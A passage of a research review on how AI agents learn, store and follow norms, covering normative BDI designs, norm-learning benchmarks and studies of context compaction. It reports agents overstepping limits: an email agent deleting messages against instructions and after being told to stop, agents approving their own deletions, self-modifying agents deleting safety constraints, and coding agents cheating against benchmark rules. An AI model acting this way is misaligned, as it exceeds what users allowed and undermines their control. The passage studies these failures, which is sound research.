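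The designs differ in where they put norms and when they let the agent break one. In *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003), obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. Kollingbaum and Norman tested the architecture on automated business transactions, where agents have to execute contracts correctly. According to Criado Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, which reviews this and later designs, NoA agents have no goals of their own, so they always try to obey norms and break them mainly when norms conflict.

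Other designs gave agents desires that could compete with their norms. BOID adds obligations to the usual beliefs, desires and intentions, and ranks the four components in a fixed order. An agent that ranks obligations above desires always follows the obligation when the two conflict. Criado Pacheco objects that such an agent treats every norm the same way whatever the circumstances. López y López instead let agents decide by sanctions and rewards, using strategies such as "fear" (obey every norm that carries a sanction), "greedy" (obey those that bring a reward) and "rebellious" (obey none). But these agents had no reason to obey when they knew of no sanction or reward.

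In all of these systems, programmers put the norms in beforehand or an authority announced them. Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues introduced EMIL-A in *On the Immergence of Norms* (2007), and its agents could instead recognise norms by watching other agents. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì defined norms as commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about. They held that a norm emerges in a society to the extent that it "immerges" in its members' minds. According to Criado Pacheco, the first EMIL agents obeyed every norm they recognised, and a later version compared the expected benefits of obeying and violating a norm.

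Criado Pacheco's own design, n-BDI, has one component for acquiring norms and another for deciding whether to comply. The agent's willingness to comply depends on its interests, its expectations and its emotions, and it then looks for the most coherent combination of beliefs, desires and norms. An early version of the design wrote each norm as a list of six items:

n = ⟨M, A, E, C, S, R⟩

M is the modality (obligation, prohibition or permission), A is the condition under which the norm becomes active, E is the condition under which it expires, C is what the norm is about, S is the sanction for breaking it, and R is the reward for respecting it. M, C and A correspond closely to von Wright's character, content and condition of application. For the ban on changing basic-economy flights, M is prohibition, A is "the ticket is basic economy" and C is "the flights change".

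### A robot that breaks a rule on purpose

Tufiş and Ganascia (2014), in *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model*, used this format in a BDI agent that can break a norm deliberately. Before adopting a norm, the agent tests whether its plans are consistent with the norms already active:

consistent(p) ⇔ (F \ P) ∩ effects(p) = ∅ and O ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅

F, P and O are the effects that active norms forbid, permit and require, and neg_effects(p) are the effects that plan p would negate. A plan passes if it negates no required effect and causes no forbidden effect except those a permission covers. Suppose an airline forbids all changes to basic-economy bookings but permits changes of cabin. A plan to change the flight fails, while a plan to change only the cabin passes.

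Their example comes from a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot's design forbids it to love the baby, Travis, who is ill and won't eat. When the robot reports this, the mother tells it to love him. The robot takes her words as an obligation, which contradicts the prohibition. It then looks for sets of compatible actions that it can't add to without causing a conflict. It finds two, one to love, feed and heal Travis and the other not to love him. The robot believes that not loving someone has worse consequences than healing them, so it chooses the first set, breaks the prohibition, and simulates love by disguising itself as a human.

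The robot reaches a humane decision, but its programmers supplied almost everything the decision depends on. They wrote the plan for healing, in which the only cure is feeding, so the robot would have had no plan to consider if Travis had needed medicine. They also wrote the plan for feeding, which requires love, and the belief about which consequences are worse. The beliefs and plans are written in Java, and the norms are written in a specially designed XML vocabulary.

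Rosie's language model removes much of this work because it can apply a generic norm to a particular case. Nobody has to write a rule about scissors or list safety scissors as a substitute. People can also state and correct norms in ordinary language.

Bădică and colleagues explain that, in the older approach, a designer who wrote the norms in logic could prove that certain bad outcomes, such as gridlock, would never occur if the agents followed the rules. A language model lacks this advantage, because the effect of an instruction to respect privacy depends on how the model represents "privacy", which nobody can read directly from the model. They also note that telling a language model a new fact does not permanently revise what it believes. A new norm must therefore be included in the model's input each time or added through another round of training.

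### Five challenges, two years on

Savarimuthu and colleagues ended with five challenges: fitting language models into existing agent architectures, the models' limited abilities, cost, data and ethics.

The architecture has become much easier to build. In 2024, researchers were expected to need a way to map a model's sentences onto actions. Tool calls now do this, increasingly through the Model Context Protocol, as Bădică and colleagues note. They also describe hybrids in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions of an otherwise traditional BDI agent. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports early experiments with one kind of hybrid, BDI agents that can rewrite their own code, in which some agents deleted their safety constraints to run faster. The guide concludes that such agents need constraints they can't modify, so a norm-following agent should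 not have free write access to its own norms.

The models' knowledge of everyday norms has improved greatly. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 pairs, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 pairs from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinions. When GPT-4.5's estimates were rounded to whole numbers, as people's ratings had to be, it still beat 553 of the 555 participants.

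The remaining errors could still cause trouble for an agent. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while the human average was 6.43. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model checking the first may miss them too.

Language models also reason well about most norms in stories. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models thirty short stories about norms such as queuing and knocking before entering, and asked eight questions about each. The models averaged 95.33% on the text versions but 83.58% on comic-strip versions, so robots like Rosie, which have to see what is going on, may reason about norms less accurately. The models did worst on metanorms, in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator, with a median accuracy of 75%. These are older models, and two of the researchers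 wrote the answer key, although outside evaluators who checked part of it agreed almost completely.

Neither study tested whether an agent acts on what it knows, and the agent in Yu and colleagues' airline runs often didn't. Reading sanctions may also be harder, because the agent must work out what other people think and want. Bădică and colleagues report that models still struggled with this in coordination games in 2025. On the second challenge, then, getting agents to follow norms reliably is still an obstacle, though knowledge of common norms largely no longer is.

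Getting a model's judgement on a norm has become cheaper. In 2024 Savarimuthu and colleagues worried about the expensive hardware needed for training and fine-tuning. Chowdhury and colleagues used models without training or fine-tuning them, and a free one, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 97.5% on their text stories, close to GPT-4o's 98.75%. If an agent consults a model about norms before every action, each consultation still costs money and causes delay, and Bădică and colleagues list both among the field's open problems.

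The shortage of data has eased more for some norms than for others. Both norm studies got good results without fine-tuning, so an agent that needs common American norms may not need a specially labelled dataset. But Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms, and Chowdhury and colleagues left culture-specific norms and institutional rules for later work. For agents that reason with explicit norms, Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people often still have to write the norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that create exceptions to them can be even harder. The thesis therefore develops an algorithm to extract those reasons from data.

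Ethical problems have eased least. The original list included privacy, transparency, reproducibility, explainability and bias, and Bădică and colleagues still counted privacy, repeatability and explainability as unsolved in 2025. Alcaraz argues that opacity has become less tolerable as regulation such as the European Union's AI Act demands more transparency. A language model can readily produce the explanations that the 2024 proposal asked for, but a plausible explanation may not give the real reason for the action. The household robot in McCarthy's story could identify the exact belief that made it break its rule, whereas a language-model agent that refuses an airline refund can only write a reason, and the customer cannot check whether that was why it refused.

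## How can an agent find out which norms hold and apply?

An airline's agent is given the written policy, but social norms are rarely written down. An agent that joins a household, an office or a group of other agents has to learn them from what the others say, do and object to. In both cases, the agent must also recognize when a norm applies and when somebody has broken one.

### Norms that spread through conversation

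In 2024 Ren and colleagues built CRSEC, which they believed was the first normative architecture for groups of language-model agents. The name stands for its modules: creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance. Each agent keeps a private database of norms, and each norm is a record with five fields:

n = ⟨c, u, α, s_act, s_val⟩

Here c is the norm in ordinary words, such as "no smoking indoors". The utility u scores the norm's importance to the agent from 1 to 100. The type α is either descriptive or injunctive, and s_act and s_val are yes-or-no flags for whether the norm is active and valid. A norm influences the agent only if both flags are on. Unlike Criado Pacheco's six-item format, the record has no separate field for the condition under which the norm applies, so the model must find the condition in the wording ("indoors").

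The first norms come from "norm entrepreneurs", agents whose descriptions make them campaign for certain standards. A model reads an entrepreneur's description and writes five norms to match. Norms then spread through conversation and observation. An agent that sees behaviour conflicting with its norms may start a conversation about it. Entrepreneurs always do, while ordinary agents decide according to their personalities. Afterwards, the listener's model reviews the conversation and writes down any norms it finds. For observation, a model turns what an agent has seen into "thoughts", and a similar prompt is used to find norms in them.

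A newly found norm starts with both flags off. Four checks, each of them a model call, decide whether to turn them on:

1. Does the norm match the conversation or thought it came from?
2. Is it new to the database?
3. Is its type correct?
4. Is it free of conflict with the norms the agent already holds?

A norm that fails any check stays inactive. The conflict check favours whichever norm arrived first, even if the agent has since seen much better evidence for the other.

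When the utilities of the norms in a database add up to more than 350, the agent condenses the database. The model sorts the norms by theme and writes one general norm for each group. If that norm passes the four checks, the specific norms become inactive. Most norms in the experiments had utilities between 80 and 100, so four or five were enough to exceed the threshold. Condensing keeps the database short, but in one of the prompts' examples, a ban on taking photos in public restrooms and a norm about being considerate become "Respect personal boundaries and comfort in public spaces". An agent that has only the general norm must infer that it mustn't take photos in public restrooms.

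To get the agent to comply with its active norms, the harness adds them to the prompt when the agent plans its day. It adds them again when the agent breaks each plan into actions, in case the norms have changed since.

Ren and colleagues tested CRSEC in Smallville, a simulated town with language-model characters. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spent two days around a café. Some liked to smoke and talk loudly, and others hated both. Three of the agents were entrepreneurs. All three opposed indoor smoking and noise, while two supported tipping and one opposed it. The researchers ran the simulation five times, and each run took about a week and cost more than $500.

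By the end of the second day, every agent had accepted the norms against indoor smoking and noise and was following them. Conflicts rose at first and then almost disappeared. Carlos, an agent who habitually smoked, started smoking in the café at 9:00 and put his cigarette out when a pregnant customer objected. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and an entrepreneur told him that it was forbidden. At 9:17 the norm against indoor smoking passed the four checks and entered his database, and the next day he reminded another smoker of it. Tipping took until the end of the second day to catch on, but did so in every run.

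It is hard to tell how much of this the agents discovered. GPT-4 had learned about indoor smoking bans in training, long before Carlos read about them. Anagnou and Salge similarly note that human-like punishment among language-model agents is less surprising given that the models learned from human data. The prompts also helped, because they instructed the listener's model to identify the conflict in a conversation and consider whether a norm would prevent it in future. Tipping is better evidence of discovery, because the agents started out evenly split. But two of the three campaigners favoured tipping, and showing how much that mattered would require a run with their views reversed.

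Thirty human evaluators each followed one agent through its two days and rated samples of its model's outputs from 1 to 7, giving an average of 5.63. Creating norms scored 6.44 and planning with them 6.43, but learning from observation scored 5.13 and the four checks 5.14. The evaluators complained that agents sometimes repeated a thought instead of extracting a norm from it, and that the importance scores barely distinguished one norm from another. CRSEC therefore scored lowest on the parts an agent would rely on most in a group where nobody explains the rules.

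### Finding out whose rules count

Groups often have several people who announce rules, some of whom nobody obeys. Von Wright's account of norms includes an authority who issues them, and a newcomer may have to find out who that is. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built an agent for this problem and tested it in a simulated farming village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. Villagers criticise neighbours who pick the wrong one.

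Before acting, the agent asks its language model whether the community would criticise the action, and then whether each chieftain would. A chieftain whose answers keep matching the community's probably has authority there. The agent tracks this with the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Every chieftain starts with the same weight. The agent predicts criticism if the chieftains who would criticise the action have more total weight than those who wouldn't. If a chieftain's answer differs from the community's, the agent then cuts that chieftain's weight, commonly by half.

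Suppose chieftain Ophilia calls for apples, a second chieftain for bananas and a third for plums, and the villagers follow Ophilia. The weights below are in that order.

| Act | Weights before | Prediction | Community's view | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick apples | 1, 1, 1 | Criticism (2 to 1) | No criticism | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Pick bananas | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Criticism (1.5 to 0.5) | Criticism | 1, 0.25, 0.5 |
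| Pick apples | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | No criticism (1 to 0.75) | No criticism | 1, 0.125, 0.25 |

After two rounds, Ophilia outweighs the other two together, and the agent can follow her. The algorithm also limits how many mistakes the agent can make. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. With n chieftains, the total after M wrong predictions is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. A chieftain who has been wrong m times still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Rearranging gives

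M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

If one of three chieftains is never wrong, the agent makes at most three wrong predictions. This guarantee holds only if the agent knows how the community really reacts. In Sarkar and colleagues' design, the language model estimates the community's view from what the agent has seen and heard, so a wrong estimate would shift the weights towards the wrong chieftain.

The experiments placed one learning agent, which ran on GPT-4 and was told to "be a good citizen", among neighbours that followed fixed rules. In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the neighbours all picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. The learning agent still picked apples when it had one neighbour. When it had five, it almost stopped, while an agent without the module kept picking them despite the criticism. In the other experiment, the neighbours all followed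 the same one of several chieftains. The agent with the module obeyed that chieftain in at least 90% of its harvests in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit.

Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. A simpler strategy, picking whatever most neighbours pick, would also have passed both experiments. The neighbours all did what they criticised others for not doing, so the results can't show whether the agent learned from their criticism or from their picks. Their conversation could even mislead. In one sample dialogue, four villagers recalled the elders' advice to diversify the harvest, then all picked bananas.

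### Learning from sanctions

Two studies from late 2026 come closer to separating these kinds of evidence. Both use arbitrary norms that no model could know from its training text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine other agents who already know a hidden norm. There are 50 norms. Some forbid a marked area or a certain exit, some require a rhythm of moving and waiting, some set the shape of a queue, and others decide who may take which seat. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but it brings an immediate public sanction, which appears as a red X on the offender:

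ω_t^j = 1 − w_t^j

Here w_t^j is 1 if agent j's move at step t is permissible under the hidden norm and 0 otherwise, so ω_t^j is 1 exactly when j breaks the norm. The newcomer sees every agent's ω, and each of its own violations also lowers its reward.

The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The harness then freezes the statement, and the newcomer has to use it to complete new tasks. A trial counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring norms and heading straight for its goals.

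| Newcomer | Goals completed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 100% | 88.0% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success, so most of its failures came from failing to work out the norm. The four small open models scored at most 3.3%. The human figure overstates typical human performance because it takes the best performance for each of 25 norms, so it mainly shows that people can solve the tasks. Opus 5 still scored 51.3% in rooms it had never seen, which suggests that it had usually learned a rule rather than just a route.

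The models' statements of the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this rule even after seeing other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, and dropped it only when it was sanctioned for a move of its own. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

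This is a serious weakness for an agent that makes bookings, because each of its own violations may harm a customer. Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' actions. The model's joint success on unfamiliar norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### What is done and what ought to be done

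An agent that infers norms from common behaviour can mistake a habit for a rule. CRSEC records the difference in its type field, but the planning prompt includes all of the agent's active norms. Once an agent has accepted that people here tip, tipping therefore goes into its plans alongside the smoking ban. The label is also debatable, because Ren and colleagues class tipping as descriptive although one of their entrepreneurs tries to get everyone to tip and the café's server asks for tips.

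In *Reading the Room*, by Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), a newcomer running on the small model Gemma 3 4B joined two other agents to answer difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a norm, such as including a smiley or writing "drendal" for "and". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others replied "No response." without explanation. The study used 48 such norms.

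Memory alone was not enough. A newcomer with a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Compliance rose when the researchers added a normative module, a separate model call that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

- Direct edit rewrites the message to resemble the other agents' messages.
- Infer and edit writes the rule down first, then applies it.
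- Theory of mind keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe and enforce.
- Contrastive compares the messages that got a reply with those that didn't.

Direct edit worked best on average, with about 61% compliance, although no rule is ever stated. Compliance was much higher for easy norms than for hard ones. Newcomers included a required tick symbol 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time, which may have more to do with counting than with norms.

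Next, the researchers gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the model wrote down a rule requiring that symbol, a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which attend to sanctions, copied fewer habits but still copied some.

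Copying can be reasonable. Young children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be the rule, but they copy less when they lose something by it. The models did not copy less when it put them at a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used for the modules, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

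Results on NormGym were more encouraging. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The test was fairly easy, since these were the model's best norms. The evidence was also much clearer, because a red X marks the offender at once, whereas "No response." could be a reaction to anything in the message. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer could have isolated the cause by dropping one habit at a time and seeing whether the other agents still replied. For future designs, they suggest asking whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a given feature.

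Sanctions are therefore better evidence of a norm than frequency is, but they reveal only what a group enforces. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation in which researchers prompted language-model agents to be highly bold and vengeful. In two of the ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished those who punished cheating. A newcomer that learned from these sanctions would correctly conclude that the group forbids punishing cheats, but its owner would probably not want it to obey that norm.

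Copying successful peers can also mislead a newcomer about which norms hold. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) models agents who share a resource. Each agent has a level of harvesting effort and a separate belief about the most it should take. In the basic model, agents revise both by imitating peers who earn more. The language-model version replaces direct copying with text about how peers have fared. An agent that takes its norms from its most successful peers learns what earns the most, which may be overharvesting in a group with weak enforcement.

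### Spotting violations in a sequence of events

Once an agent knows a norm, it has to recognise the situations the norm covers. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early pilot with 80 computer-generated stories about a family of four. Each story was a list of 6 to 30 events ("Emily moved the tomato to the white crate"), with ringing phones and meowing cats as distractions. The models had to check each story against ten household norms, such as that nobody should enter an occupied bathroom and that fruit and vegetables other than bananas belong in the refrigerator. Three people judged every story, and their majority view served as the answer key.

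GPT-4 agreed with the key in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. These figures overstate how well the models detect violations. GPT-4 raised a false alarm in only 4% of the cases without a violation, but it missed 51% of the violations that people saw. These rates and GPT-4's overall accuracy imply that only about a fifth of the cases contained a violation, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%, well above Llama 2 and close to Mixtral.

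The models did better with prohibitions (82% on average) than with obligations (68%). He et al. suggest that training text may contain more prohibitions. Another possible reason is that breaking a prohibition leaves an event in the list, such as someone entering the bathroom. Breaking an obligation often leaves nothing, so the model has to notice what is missing. The airline agent faces the same difficulty with its duty to get a "yes" before changing a booking.

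The newer models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested in 2026 scored far higher. Even the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, answered 92% of the questions correctly on text stories and 76.66% on comic strips. GPT-4o scored 92.5% on the comic strips. The models had improved, but the stories were also easier. Each was about 100 words long and centred on one familiar norm, which somebody kept or broke, sometimes with praise, advice or a scolding. Any violation made up most of the plot, while in the pilot it could be one line among thirty.

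Here the models were more accurate on violations than on compliance, with median accuracies of 95.8% and 90.6% across text and images. On the comic strips, they had trouble with the order of events, such as whether someone was keeping the norm at the start. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the stories and drawn the comics, but it still came first when a different image generator redrew the six littering stories.

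### The word "must"

A norm's wording can also influence whether a model classifies it as an obligation. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must", "ought to" and "should" to 445 sentences about duties and 445 everyday statements, then asked models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 98% of the everyday statements as obligations with the added words, compared with 2% without them. "You should have an umbrella when it rains", for example, gives sensible advice without imposing a duty.

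The researchers also collected ratings from people and from GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation):

| | People, without the words | People, with them | GPT-4o, without the words | GPT-4o, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday statements | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

People responded to the wording too, but they also distinguished duties from everyday matters, whereas GPT-4o relied almost entirely on the wording. Its low score of 0.30 means that it overlooked most duties stated without an explicit "must". If a policy says "basic-economy tickets are final", an agent with this bias might read it merely as information. It might also give too much weight to a customer's request phrased as an obligation, such as "you must move my flight".

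Part of the effect comes from how the question was worded. The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term for language about duties, and a sentence with "must" arguably qualifies. When Park and colleagues instead asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes to almost none of the everyday statements, with or without the added words, though some other models still said yes. The added words also made little difference when the models read 110 stories about someone unable to fulfil an obligation and had to decide whether it still held.

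The researchers reduced this error with a simple change to the prompt, adding four solved examples and asking the model to reason before answering. Across six models, the models called 88% of everyday statements with added words obligations before the change and 28% after it. The share for sentences about duties stayed at 95%. All the sentences were in English, and the models date from 2024.

### Matching requests to written policies

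Organisations' policies contain many prohibitions, and an agent has to decide which of them, if any, a request would break. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, built a test of this with nine policies and 225 requests to a technology company's AI system. About half of the requests comply, and many of those were written to share words with a policy. For example, one policy forbids asking for session cookies or temporary session files, and a harmless request asks to store the user's own working files temporarily. When a request does break a policy, the model has to name the right one.

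Cisneros-Velarde tested six open models with thirteen methods each. The models' best accuracies ranged from 33.33% to 55.11%. gpt-oss-120B, the largest of the six, scored highest when given all nine policies in a single prompt. It missed few violations, but it named the right policy for only about 56% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flagged about 46% of the permitted ones.

Gemma 3 1B, with only a billion parameters, came close with 53.33%, but it approved almost everything and correctly identified under 1% of all requests as violations of the right policy. About 53% of the requests were compliant, so approving every request would have earned about the same score. Cisneros-Velarde takes the small model's score as a reason to consider small models, but the detailed results don't support that.

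Checking the policies one at a time halved gpt-oss-120B's accuracy to 27.56% and reduced that of two smaller models to zero, although the method is an obvious one when the clauses are already written down and should help a model concentrate. One likely cause is that false alarms add up. If a model wrongly flags a harmless request in 10% of its checks, and the errors are independent, the request has only a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of passing all nine checks.

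The one-at-a-time method worked better for most models with two changes. The model first wrote a step-by-step plan for carrying out the request. It then had to answer whether the plan was associated with the action that the policy forbids, rather than whether the request complied. These changes raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from zero to 53.33%, its best result, with correct answers on both permitted and forbidden requests. More elaborate methods, in which the model argued both sides before deciding, mostly did worse. Cisneros-Velarde chose models that a company could run on its own machines, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

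## How can norms be stored so that the agent does not lose them?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to Yue, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary, and her instruction was lost in the process. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called this a "rookie mistake" because she had tried the setup only on a small test inbox.

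The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents it as such. She had also tried beforehand to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, and in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wonders whether she missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could produce this behaviour. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but not to act. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A script then told the agent to keep going, without authorising any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards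 in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary included it.

When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In some of these, it wrote its own approval and acted on it, or asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrasings of "keep going", so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

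### Measuring what a summary keeps

A side constraint is a user's standing instruction about how to do a task, which leaves the goal unchanged. Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT around five kinds:

| Kind | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to tools | Never put my name in a reply or tool call |
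| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Metric units, not imperial |
| Output | The form of its replies | Bullet points only |

They wrote three constraints of each kind and inserted them, one at a time, at the start of long histories of chat, tool use or web research. After each history was compacted, a model judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints.

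Results varied widely around that average. Two of the eight compaction setups did not use a language model to write a summary (one kept only the last five turns), and they preserved almost nothing. The only proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, did much better than the rest, and without it the average is about 6%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research histories but 6.7% in chats. The researchers had made each chat history by joining many separate conversations, so an instruction from the first had little to do with what followed.

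Wang and colleagues also wanted to know how much a constraint still influenced behaviour. They had a model choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response to a request. Since guessing gives the right answer about half the time, they corrected the results with a measure called effective retention:

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the compliance rate after compaction, c_full is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and c_ub is the rate when the constraint comes immediately after the summary. An effective retention of 1 means that compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means that compliance was no higher than if the user had never given the instruction. For gpt-oss-120b with tool-use histories and OpenClaw's prompt, c_comp was 60.7%, c_full was 46.1% and c_ub was 98.4%, which gives an effective retention of about 0.28.

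Compaction is only part of the problem. When the model received the same histories uncompacted, with the constraint at the top, it complied just 65.1% of the time. An instruction 100,000 tokens back has lost much of its influence, so a norm's position in the context matters as well as whether the harness keeps it.

Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve lasting constraints raised retention on the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, another open model. A separate constraint extractor worked far better. This small model checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. The harness adds those instructions to a list outside the history and places the list after the summary at every compaction. With the extractor, retention rose to between 90.3% and 95.1%, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%.

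These tests were fairly easy for the extractor because the constraints began with "For the rest of this session", the sort of signal it looks for. It is prompted to skip doubtful cases and instructions that apply only to the current task. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" arguably applied only to the current task, so the extractor might have missed it.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

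*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models in the coding harness OpenCode, on tasks that needed many compactions. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. A model then checked each summary for the three rules.

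| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The models lost these rules even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. The first summary in a run lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of this growth is expected because a lost rule rarely comes back, but some may be due to differences in how often the models compact. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the late summaries come disproportionately from GPT-5.3-Codex, which loses more rules.

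Benchmark scores may not show these losses. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the harness compacted the context earlier and more often, because the agents could reread their own files to see what they had built. They could not recover the rules this way, since no file contained them.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. A model found 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, and 81% of them appeared in the next summary (75.5% according to a second judge). The summaries omitted only 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

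The averages of 17% and 81% can both be right. ConPACT put a single instruction at the start of a long history, much of it unrelated, and several of its summarisers were weak. The real sessions used Claude Code, which has different models and a different summarising prompt, and users mostly gave instructions about the work in hand. The two studies also counted different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints behind the 81% were feature requirements, which are part of the goal and so aren't side constraints under Wang and colleagues' definition. Without them, the 81% falls to roughly 74%, and for scope exclusions alone it is about 63%. Anyone building an agent needs to measure the rate for their own model, prompt and kind of task.

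### When a missing rule becomes a broken one

An agent that has lost a rule may not break it, because the situation the rule covers may never come up. Salle and colleagues found that between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that were missing from the summary (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those still in it (3 of 1,040), a difference that could easily be chance. In the real sessions, among constraints that came up again, agents violated 29% of the missing ones and 19% of the others, which could also be chance. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that cheated, 10 had done so before the first compaction, so the study didn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

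In a more direct test, *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave the agent a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then some harmless work, and then always a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models ever broke a rule. After the history was compacted once, they took the forbidden action in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule.

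The agents never broke the rule in the 90 trials where a judge model found it in the summary, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 trials where it was missing. Some of these trials included text planted to disrupt the summary, but a recheck of 81 compaction trials by three judge models gave nearly the same violation rates, 0% and 40%.

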